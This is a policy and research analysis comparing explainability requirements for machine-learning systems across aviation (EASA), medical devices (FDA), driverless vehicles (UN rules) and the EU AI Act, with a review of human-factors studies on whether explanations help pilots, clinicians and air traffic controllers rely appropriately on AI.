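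The aircraft detector shows how both scales matter. As a traffic display for pilots, it resembles EASA's example for level 1A, which calls for no new explanation in the cockpit. Cima and colleagues also consider the same detector on an autonomous aircraft, where losing traffic alerts without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course would count as catastrophic. In that role, the detector would probably be too critical for EASA to accept under the initial limits.

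### How much of this needs an interpretability method

Very few of the 19 objectives require a method for explaining the model. An applicant can meet EXP-01 and EXP-02 with documents. EXP-04 to EXP-09 require uncertainty estimates, monitors and a recorder. EXP-18 requires training material, and EXP-19 requires a warning. Most of the remaining operational objectives concern interface design.

Only EXP-03 refers directly to explainability methods. Meeting EXP-12 may require one if the explanation includes the weight the network gave each factor, but an applicant could choose other content from EASA's list. For example, Cima and colleagues propose that the aircraft detector show the pilot an enlarged picture of whatever it detects. If the picture contains an aircraft, the pilot knows the detection is correct without learning how the network made it.

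The enlarged picture does not help anyone find an aircraft that the network has missed, and it works only for outputs that a person can check by looking. No single picture would confirm a recommended diversion airport, for example, because that choice depends on weather, fuel and traffic.

EASA uses "explainability" to cover ordinary monitoring and good displays, which arguably stretches the word. The wider meaning has practical advantages, since a warning that the camera is outside its ODD may help a pilot more than a faithful account of what the network computed from a useless image. But an applicant could also describe a system as meeting most of the explainability objectives when nobody, including its own engineers, understood what the network had learned.

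### Validity without a means of compliance

Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance. Other objectives also lack one, including EXP-01, EXP-04 and EXP-10, but most of these require something an authority can inspect, such as a list of stakeholders or a working monitor. EXP-17 instead requires the explanation itself to have a property, validity, that EASA does not define.

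"Valid" could mean at least two things. An explanation might match what the model computed, which is fidelity, or its claims about the world might be true. Suppose the gear system reports that it is lowering the gear because the aircraft is on final approach below 2,000 feet. That may be where the aircraft is, but if the network responded to the position of the flaps instead, the explanation has poor fidelity. It could still be clear, relevant, brief and well timed, and so appear to satisfy EXP-11 to EXP-16.

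The difference would show if the crew set the flaps early. The system would then lower the gear at the wrong moment, after its explanations had led the crew to expect something else. A trial with pilots might not reveal the problem, since they could understand the explanations and believe them. Testers would have to vary the height and the flaps separately in a simulator to see which one changed the network's output.

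EASA's definition of explainability includes the word "reliable", so the agency presumably intends some form of fidelity. Until it describes acceptable evidence, each applicant would have to propose its own test of validity and persuade EASA to accept it.

### From guidance to rules

The objectives could bind a particular applicant before any general rule exists. When the ordinary rules do not cover a feature of an aircraft, EASA can write a special condition, which is an additional requirement for that project. EASA expects to use special conditions for the first learned systems, guided by the Concept Paper. Public examples of special conditions for a neural network in a real aircraft are hard to find, so it is unclear how strictly EASA would apply an objective such as EXP-17.

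EASA published its first proposal for general AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft that EASA opens to public comment. This one, written partly in response to the EU AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with means of compliance and guidance. It focuses on levels 1 and 2, AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

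Explainability remains one of the main elements of the framework, which Halldale describes as covering all fields of aviation and adjusting its demands to a system's authority and effect on safety. Issue 2 has an ethics objective that operators should know when they are interacting with AI. In slides from November 2025, EASA appears to move this subject to explainability, and to move over-reliance from ethics to human factors. Moving over-reliance makes sense because researchers can measure it in trials with operators.

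As of September 2026, EASA had not responded to comments on this proposal or published the second one, which will link the framework to existing aviation rules. A means of compliance for validity would be the most useful addition to the final text.

SAE and EUROCAE, industry bodies that publish technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing aeronautical products that use machine learning. It could eventually have a role similar to the one DO-178C has for conventional software. EASA intends its rules to refer to industry standards where they apply and to supplement them where necessary.

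In the United States, the FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles and future work, but it has no numbered explainability objectives like EASA's and gives much less detail about audiences. The FAA distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and it wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low.

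### Passengers and absent operators

EASA names the people who develop a system, approve it, work with it or analyse what it did as needing explainability. It does not name passengers. Objective EXP-01 leaves the list of stakeholders open, so an applicant could add passengers but is not required to. Cima and colleagues describe regulators as expert proxies for the public, which could justify leaving passengers out.

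Before approval, it is reasonable for an authority to act as a proxy for passengers, who cannot assess a neural network any more than they can assess the strength of a wing. This works less well after an accident, when an injured passenger may want to know who was responsible. Applicants must supply recordings for official investigations, but EASA notes that these investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to establish the responsibility of individuals.

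In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August, with a period of consolidation to follow. EASA (2026) extends the guidance to level 3, where the operator may be remote or not present at all. It also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit representations such as rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning could make EXP-02 harder to satisfy because developers specify a reward instead of the right answer for each situation, so they have less to compare the model's behaviour with when they look for anything unintended.

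The operational objectives still make sense for a remote operator, but the task changes. Someone who supervises several drones needs to know first which of them requires attention, and then why. Without an operator, the operational objectives have no audience. In Issue 2, EASA already saw no need for operator explanations at level 3B, but expected development and post-operations explainability to be necessary at every level. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA also described a level 0, for systems that gather or analyse information without direct contact with an operator or any link to decisions.

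On a fully autonomous passenger flight, engineers, authorities and investigators would still receive explanations, but the only people on board would be passengers. If the ODD monitor detected an unsafe condition, there would be no pilot to receive the warning that EXP-19 requires, so the system would have to respond by itself or warn someone on the ground who could respond.

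## What medicine, road vehicles and the EU AI Act ask for

EASA's numbered explainability objectives have no close counterpart in medicine or road transport. Medical regulators concentrate on what people need to know about a device's purpose, performance and limits. The new international rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety case. The EU AI Act requires documents for authorities and instructions for the organisations that use a system. To compare these regimes, it helps to ask who must understand the system, what they must understand, what form the information takes, and who checks that they have understood it.

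### Transparency for clinicians and patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly consider transparency relevant to people who use a device, patients who receive care with it, and others who make decisions about it, such as hospital administrators and insurers (FDA, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). EASA's list is narrower and does not name passengers.

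The regulators recommend explaining the device's medical purpose, how its output should affect a clinician's judgement, how well it performs, and any known biases or gaps in its data. They also see value in explaining the model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output or the basis for that output, but only when this information is available and easy to understand. The maker of a network that nobody can explain could therefore follow the principles in full without describing its logic.

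The form depends on the audience. Specialists may need technical language, while patients may need plain language. A warning may work better on the screen at a risky step than in a manual. The principles are voluntary, so nobody checks compliance with them directly.

### What the FDA wants to see

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes similar recommendations for what applicants should submit before selling a device in the United States. It is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation" on the FDA's website. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The final version will not be binding either, although the law requires some of the underlying duties, such as providing adequate directions for use.

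Take a hypothetical program that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Under the draft, its labelling should tell the radiologist:

- that the device uses AI, what its output means and how to use it
- which X-ray machines and settings it works with
- where the development data came from, which patients they represent and how experts established the right answers
- how well the device performed in validation, with confidence intervals and separate results for important groups of patients
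- its known limitations, such as a rare form of the condition that few training images showed.

The labelling should also describe the model's architecture in general terms. This is the closest it comes to explaining how the model works internally, and the radiologist could not learn from it why the program flagged a particular image.

Performance figures can be as hard to interpret as an explanation. Suppose the program detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 90% of other patients, and 20 in every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. It will flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 patients who do not have one, so only about 16% of its warnings will be right. This is the positive predictive value, one of the metrics the FDA suggests for labelling. A radiologist who knows it can judge how much weight to give a warning far better than one told only that the program is "90% accurate".

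The authority has to understand how the applicant arrived at its figures. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor in quality. That app may look more accurate only because it rejects the difficult cases. If it rejects 20 of 100 photographs and gets 76 of the remaining 80 right, its accuracy is 95%, but this falls to 76% if all the rejected photographs count as errors. The FDA recommends this kind of worst-case calculation. An interpretability method applied to the model would not reveal the problem, because the problem lies in which photographs reach the model.

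The FDA checks all this by reviewing the applicant's file. For many devices, it must decide whether the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A device with a neural network can qualify as equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and, among other conditions, raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

### Testing users instead of explaining the model

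The FDA accepts that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network well enough for a user to fully understand the basis of its recommendations, even with full information about its inputs, nodes and weights, but it does not conclude that such networks are unacceptable. It warns that users may misread an output or be unable to check it, especially if they have little training, have to act urgently, or are using a model with no evident biological mechanism. Its remedy is to test whether users can find and understand the important information and apply it in clinical decisions.

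The FDA expects formal validation with users if a user could cause serious harm by doing a task wrongly or skipping it. For other devices, an applicant may choose to test usability as evidence that its labels, training or displays control a risk. For a complex device, the FDA suggests a clinical study that examines how users interpret the outputs and act on them. A study of the X-ray program could include some wrong flags and count how often radiologists overrode them. This would be far stronger evidence than IEEE 7001's check that a manual exists.

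The FDA thinks explanatory displays can help users, but that a badly designed one could "significantly mislead" them, so it advises applicants to validate these displays with appropriate tests. If users can switch a heat map on or off, the applicant should also describe how that choice could affect their decisions. But the draft's advice on these displays does not specify whether a test must compare the heat map with what the network computed. EASA's validity objective has a similar gap.

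Some of the evidence the FDA's draft cites for transparency is weaker than it looks. The draft mentions research in which transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and other research in which a model card (a short standard summary of a model) increased users' trust. Neither result shows that people rely on devices appropriately, because good information about a poor device should make them less willing to use it.

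Patients receive some information through the public summary that accompanies most FDA authorisations. For an AI device, the FDA recommends that the summary describe the type of model, the data, the uncertainty of its predictions and any plans for updates, but applicants may leave out trade secrets. A patient could learn from the summary whether the validation data included people of their age or ethnicity, but it would not explain what happened in their own case.

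### Where an explanation can replace review

An explanation can determine whether the FDA reviews a medical program, because American law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists among the conditions that the software must not analyse medical images and must support or make recommendations to a health professional. The statute also requires that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

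The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, the agency still considers whether the professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, for AI and non-AI software alike. The X-ray program would remain a device however well its results were explained, because it analyses images. A program that suggests a drug from a patient's written records might not need review.

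This relies more on the explanation than anything in the draft guidance does. The clinician does part of the authority's job, and the FDA does not examine the explanation before the product is sold. If the explanation were unfaithful, the clinician would be reviewing reasoning that the system did not use.

For generative AI, the FDA is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper proposing a "competency assessment", with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use (summarised in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The discussion paper is not policy, and comments are open until 19 October.

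### Safety cases for road vehicles

Two voluntary documents show how the vehicle industry handles learned systems. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, builds on existing standards for vehicle safety. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned part, examine its data, add protective measures around it and argue, with evidence, that the result is safe. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020 for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics the safety case must address, including how passengers and pedestrians may behave, but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road tests.

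Suppose a developer claims that a driverless shuttle will stop for pedestrians after dark. It could support the claim with track tests under different lighting, simulations, and a radar that detects obstacles the camera misses. It could also analyse the network to show that it responds to a person's shape, not to the street lamps in most of the training images. This would be a reason to expect similar results on untested streets. Another developer might support the same claim with more varied tests and no analysis of the network. The assessor has to understand both arguments, but only the first requires understanding an explanation of the network.

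International law is moving in the same direction. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They apply to automation levels 3 to 5, from vehicles that may ask a person to take over to vehicles that never need one.

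Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The vehicle may not rely on a system that modifies itself by learning in real time. The proposal for the global regulation also calls for a comprehensive safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulations. Minutes from March 2026 on the same site describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

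An authority that cannot apply a simple pass mark has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is sound. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle from one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks, so a weakness that one authority overlooks could reach all of them. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Bennett Jones note that Canada must pass its own regulation before the rules bind anyone there.

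Monitoring partly makes up for what nobody understood beforehand. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on their vehicles' performance, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data and keep them available for oversight. This can expose a mistake that no engineer foresaw, but only after a vehicle has made it on a public road. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month of adoption, while the secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected January 2027.

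People in the vehicle receive information mainly so that they use the vehicle properly. A draft guidance document for the UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how the driving system and its users interact. China plans national standards with stronger requirements for user training and information to prevent misuse (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). Neither account mentions a duty to explain the network's reasoning to a user.

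The rules do not cover assisted driving systems, which a driver must supervise throughout. A separate regulation, UN Regulation No. 171, covers those. The driver of such a system arguably needs to understand its limits more than a robotaxi passenger does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across industries and places its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates job applicants, creditworthiness or emergency calls, and AI in certain regulated products. Articles 11, 13 and 14 each concern a different audience.

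Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the maker, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Authorities and assessment bodies must be able to judge from it whether the system complies. It has to cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the tests. Describing the general logic does not require explaining each output, so a provider could probably meet that requirement for a neural network by describing its architecture, what it optimises and how it was trained, without knowing which features the network had learned to detect.

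Article 13 is for deployers, the organisations or people who use a system under their own authority. The system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with clear and correct instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording doesn't clearly require every system to have that ability, and the Act doesn't define "interpret". A provider might argue that a radiologist can interpret "collapsed lung, 80%" from good performance data. A stricter reader could answer that the radiologist would then know only what the number means, not why the system produced it.

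The deployer will often be a hospital, but a clinician sees the output. Article 14 covers the clinician by requiring that the system be designed so people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly with any interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This comes close to requiring appropriate reliance, but Article 14 does not require a trial to show that real overseers achieve it.

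Compliance checks are weaker for some systems than for others. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and an authority may investigate later. For products such as medical devices, under the 2024 text, an independent body checks the AI requirements as part of the existing product assessment. In Europe, the maker of the X-ray program would have to satisfy that body about the program's instructions and human oversight as well as its clinical performance.

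Articles 11, 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation and vehicle rules. A pilot's right to useful information will therefore depend on the final form of EASA's proposals, and a driver's right will depend on future rules for approving vehicles.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

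These requirements do not yet apply to any provider of a high-risk system. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason the European Commission gave for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. These standards do for the Act roughly what means of compliance do in aviation. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft at the end of 2025.

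The standard's final wording matters a lot because "sufficiently transparent" is so open to interpretation. A standard that only required the instructions to contain certain items would make Article 13 easy to check, like IEEE 7001. Requiring providers to test whether overseers can spot wrong outputs would bring the Act closer to the FDA's approach.

### Who receives what

The table compares what each regime gives the five audiences. The medicine column describes the FDA's draft and the joint principles, and the aviation column describes Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper.

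| Audience | Aviation (EASA) | Medicine (FDA) | Driverless vehicles (UN) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Explanations of the model, by methods the applicant chooses | No separate explanation requirement | No separate explanation requirement | No separate explanation requirement |
| Authority | Development evidence, including explanations | Data, performance, labelling and user tests | Safety case, audits and test results | Technical documentation, including general logic |
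| Operator | Explanations that suit the system's authority and the task | Labelling and displays, with tests of understanding for some devices | Rules on interaction with users | Instructions, and a design that allows oversight |
| Investigator | Recorded inputs, outputs and operator actions | Separate rules on reporting deaths and injuries | Stored driving data and incident reports | Automatic logs |
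| Affected person | Not named | Public summary | Passengers as users; nothing apparent for pedestrians | Outside Articles 11, 13 and 14; a limited right in Article 86 |

The people a system affects are the audience these regimes most often leave out. Medicine does the most for them, probably because patients consent to their treatment and sometimes operate a device themselves. A pedestrian does not consent to encountering a driverless car and has no manual or screen to consult, so any explanation would have to come after an accident.

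Engineers are missing from these requirements for a different reason. Outside aviation, these regimes mostly require the maker to produce evidence and let it decide how well its own staff should understand the network.

Investigators usually receive data and have to work out the explanation themselves. The AI Act, for instance, requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it has no general requirement to record why the system gave an output.

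## What operators need, and whether explanations help them

EASA, the FDA and the EU AI Act mostly specify what an operator should receive. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, instead specifies what the operator must know to do a task. A pilot who follows the runway detector needs to notice when it has mistaken a taxiway for a runway, but does not need to know how training set its weights. Researchers can test whether pilots notice such errors and whether an explanation makes them more likely to do so.

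### Knowing what is happening

The usual name for this kind of understanding is situation awareness. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, divides it into three levels:

1. Perception is noticing the relevant things in the surroundings. The pilot sees that the detector has drawn a box around a strip of lights.
2. Comprehension is grasping what they mean for the task. The pilot realises that the lights belong to the taxiway.
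3. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next. The pilot expects the guidance to take the aircraft down onto the taxiway within a minute.

Research on remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras, uses the same levels. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes Endsley's model as the most widely used in air traffic management.

Endsley also devised a test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays and asks, for example, which strip the detector has selected, whether the aircraft is above or below the glide path, and where it will be in 30 seconds. The researcher compares the answers with what the simulator recorded. Suppose nine pilots out of ten know that the detector has selected something, but only four know that it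 is the taxiway. Their perception is good but their comprehension is poor, which suggests that the display needs to identify the strip more clearly.

The test has an advantage over a questionnaire because people who have misread a situation usually don't know it, and may rate their own awareness highly. Its main weakness is that it relies on memory. A pilot who knows where to look for the height may not remember the figure once the screen goes blank. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time how long people take to answer. SAGAT also covers only what the researcher thought to ask. If no question concerns the detector's condition, a pilot can get full marks without knowing that the camera is outside its ODD.

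### What the machine should reveal

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) applies the three levels to agents, meaning software that plans or acts with some independence. At level 1, the operator learns the agent's goal, its current state and what it proposes to do. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is. For an assistant that suggests a diversion airport, the three levels might be "divert to Lyon", "the nearer airport has a crosswind above your limit" and "you will land with 40 minutes of fuel, but the wind forecast is uncertain".

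Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty young adults each directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at level 1, eight with level 2 added and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent.

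Anyone who always accepted the recommendation would therefore have been right in only 15 of the 24 missions, so participants could do well only by accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. This makes the experiment more informative than many later ones. Participants got better at telling good plans from bad as the transparency level rose. They also trusted the agent more and found it more usable, and their workload and response time did not increase.

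This result is encouraging, but it doesn't transfer easily to certification. The participants were not professional operators, and the information came from a simulated agent whose reasoning the researchers knew. An interpretability method applied to a neural network might produce level 2 information that is wrong. The study also shows only that the levels help in combination, since no participant saw level 3 without the other two.

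### Trust that matches the system

Higher trust, which Mercado and colleagues counted as a benefit, is only a benefit if the system deserves it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to ignore a good one.

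Operators need to know how a system's reliability changes with conditions, as well as its average. Suppose the runway detector is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time when the sun is low. A pilot who assumes it is about 95% reliable on every approach may be right on average over a year, but will trust it far too much when the sun is low. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust varies with different levels of capability. They also say that people base their trust on three things: how the automation has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it for. Explanations mainly concern how it works. A pilot can learn how it has performed from experience or published error rates, without any account of the network's reasoning.

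Researchers need to measure understanding, trust and appropriate reliance separately. They can test understanding by asking people to predict what the system will do in a new case. They usually measure trust with a rating scale. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have to observe what people do in a test that includes cases where the system is wrong.

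### A usability rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

CS 25.1302, the existing European rule on flight-deck design, covers equipment that the flight crew uses from their normal seats. The applicant must show that qualified pilots, trained in its use, can safely perform their tasks with it. The rule breaks this down as follows:

- The crew must have the controls and information their tasks require, in a clear and unambiguous form and with suitable precision.
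- They must be able to reach and use these in a way that fits the urgency, frequency and length of the task.
- Where safety depends on it, they must be able to tell what effect their own actions have had.
- The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene.
- As far as practicable, the design must let the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect of them.

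None of this requires an account of how the equipment works internally. The demand for predictable behaviour comes closest to requiring one, and it may be the hardest for a learned system to meet. A detector that fails when the sun is low is predictable if the crew learned this in their training, but one that fails on a few scattered images for unknown reasons is arguably unpredictable, even if it rarely fails.

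The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators lack a working model of a system. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, a function Boeing had added that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS involved no machine learning and relied on a single sensor for that angle. When the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches, it stopped, then began again five seconds later.

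In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed after such a failure, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) lists several contributing factors. Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would react were consistent with industry guidelines at the time but turned out to be incorrect. Boeing had also not correctly enabled the warning for disagreement between the two angle sensors, so it did not appear.

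The crew needed to know that the function existed, which sensor it used, and that it would activate again after they countered it. They lacked this information, though a single page could have provided it. The engineers who wrote the software could presumably trace every line of it to a requirement, but their complete understanding did not help the crew.

The missing page was only part of the problem. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure for a tail that moves by itself, and Boeing told them about MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 still crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had used the switches that cut power to the tail's motor but could not then move the tail by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot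 Performance*, found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false sensor reading and the several alerts it set off at once. A pilot may understand a system well on the ground and still be unable to work out what it is doing while a stall warning is sounding. This is a reason to test operators with realistic failures, and it applies equally to operators who are given explanations of a neural network.

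### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Suppose a pilot has to accept or reject the detector's answer on each of 100 simulated approaches, and the detector is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The pilot is correct to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. The figures below are invented.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
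|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 74 | 14 | 88 | 80 |
| Answer with an explanation that exposes errors | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises the pilot's agreement with the detector from 76% to 88%, but accuracy stays at 80% because the pilot accepts six more right answers and six more wrong ones. The unchanged accuracy understates the harm, since wrongly accepting a taxiway could kill people, while wrongly rejecting a runway usually means flying another approach. The explanation in the last row is far more useful but hardly changes overall agreement, so a study that measured only agreement would rank it well below the persuasive one.

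*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated its price or only the result. People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow it more closely when it was helpful. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them.

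In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. About 1,600 online participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but those who also saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence figure. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

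In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (both figures are corrected for small samples). Combinations tended to gain when the person was the better of the two and to lose when the AI was. Neither an explanation nor a confidence figure made a significant difference to whether the combination beat the better of the two.

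This weakens the argument, which certification applicants may be tempted to make, that a fallible network becomes safe once a person with an explanation supervises it. Most of these experiments did not involve licensed professionals who had trained for months on one system, so the average is weak evidence about any particular cockpit. But it is enough to require applicants who make this argument to prove it for their own system.

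Newer systems can produce fluent explanations in words, and these have the same problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check.

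### Trials with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers are a harder test because they are experts with their own ways of solving problems. Most trials concern conflicts, where two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. Aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report the main trial of MAHALO, a project under SESAR, the EU's research programme on air traffic management. The trial involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand and, some weeks later, supervised an agent that proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. The advice either imitated the controller's own style, imitated the group's style, or came from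 a model that ignored their preferences and optimised for safe separation and short detours. The display showed either the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with both the diagram and a written reason that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded less favourably to more explanation. In one Italian scenario, agreement with the group-style advice rose as explanation increased, while agreement with the other two kinds fell.

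Westin and colleagues suggest a sensible reason. The fuller displays revealed the distance the system was aiming for, so controllers could compare it with the margin they preferred. When the optimised advice in that scenario came with the full explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to the advised one changed the distance by a median of zero, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. This result is worth following up but isn't firm, because each group had only nine controllers and the researchers made the split afterwards. But it does show how an explanation can work properly and still lower acceptance. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier account of the project, uses the term "peculiar AI" for this situation, in which the system does something strange for reasons the controller understands.

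Acceptance is also a poor measure because it may depend on the source of the advice as well as its content. In MUFASA, the project before MAHALO, 16 controllers received replays of their own past solutions, disguised as advice from a machine. They accepted these more often and faster than other advice, yet some controllers rejected their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) investigated possible causes, including bias against the source, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. If that bias is part of the reason, better explanations of the solution itself would not remove it.

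ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, compared three displays for a program that searches for solutions by repeatedly selecting and altering the best candidates. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested the displays on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students close to qualifying. The "black box" display showed the proposed routes, the turning points and the smallest distance between aircraft. A heat map added the safe and dangerous areas the search had explored. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with less efficient alternatives and the last moment to act.

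In interviews afterwards, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. The explanations also did not improve participants' ratings of how well they understood why the program had proposed its solution. In easy scenarios, these ratings were 4.33 out of 5 with the black box, 4.33 with the heat map and 4.22 with the storyboard. In hard scenarios, all three scored 3.44. Controllers warned that the heat map could hide information on the radar screen, and that studying a storyboard could distract them from other traffic.

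A later paper reaches a more favourable conclusion from what appear to be the same 21 people. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared only the black box and the heat map, and measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Their workload index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). They also report that people were more willing to use the tool with it (p = 0.048). They calculated this willingness from two questionnaire items, and Hurter and colleagues used the same two items to reach the opposite result:

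| Questionnaire item, average out of 5 (Hurter and colleagues) | Black box | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| "I would like to use this tool in the future" | 3.22 | 2.23 |
| "I like the new decision support interface" | 3.78 | 2.67 |

Until someone reconciles the two papers, neither is a good basis for a claim about willingness. The workload result is separate and may be sound, but participants studied each display for up to a minute and had only one conflict to solve. A controller watching a whole sector would rarely have that long.

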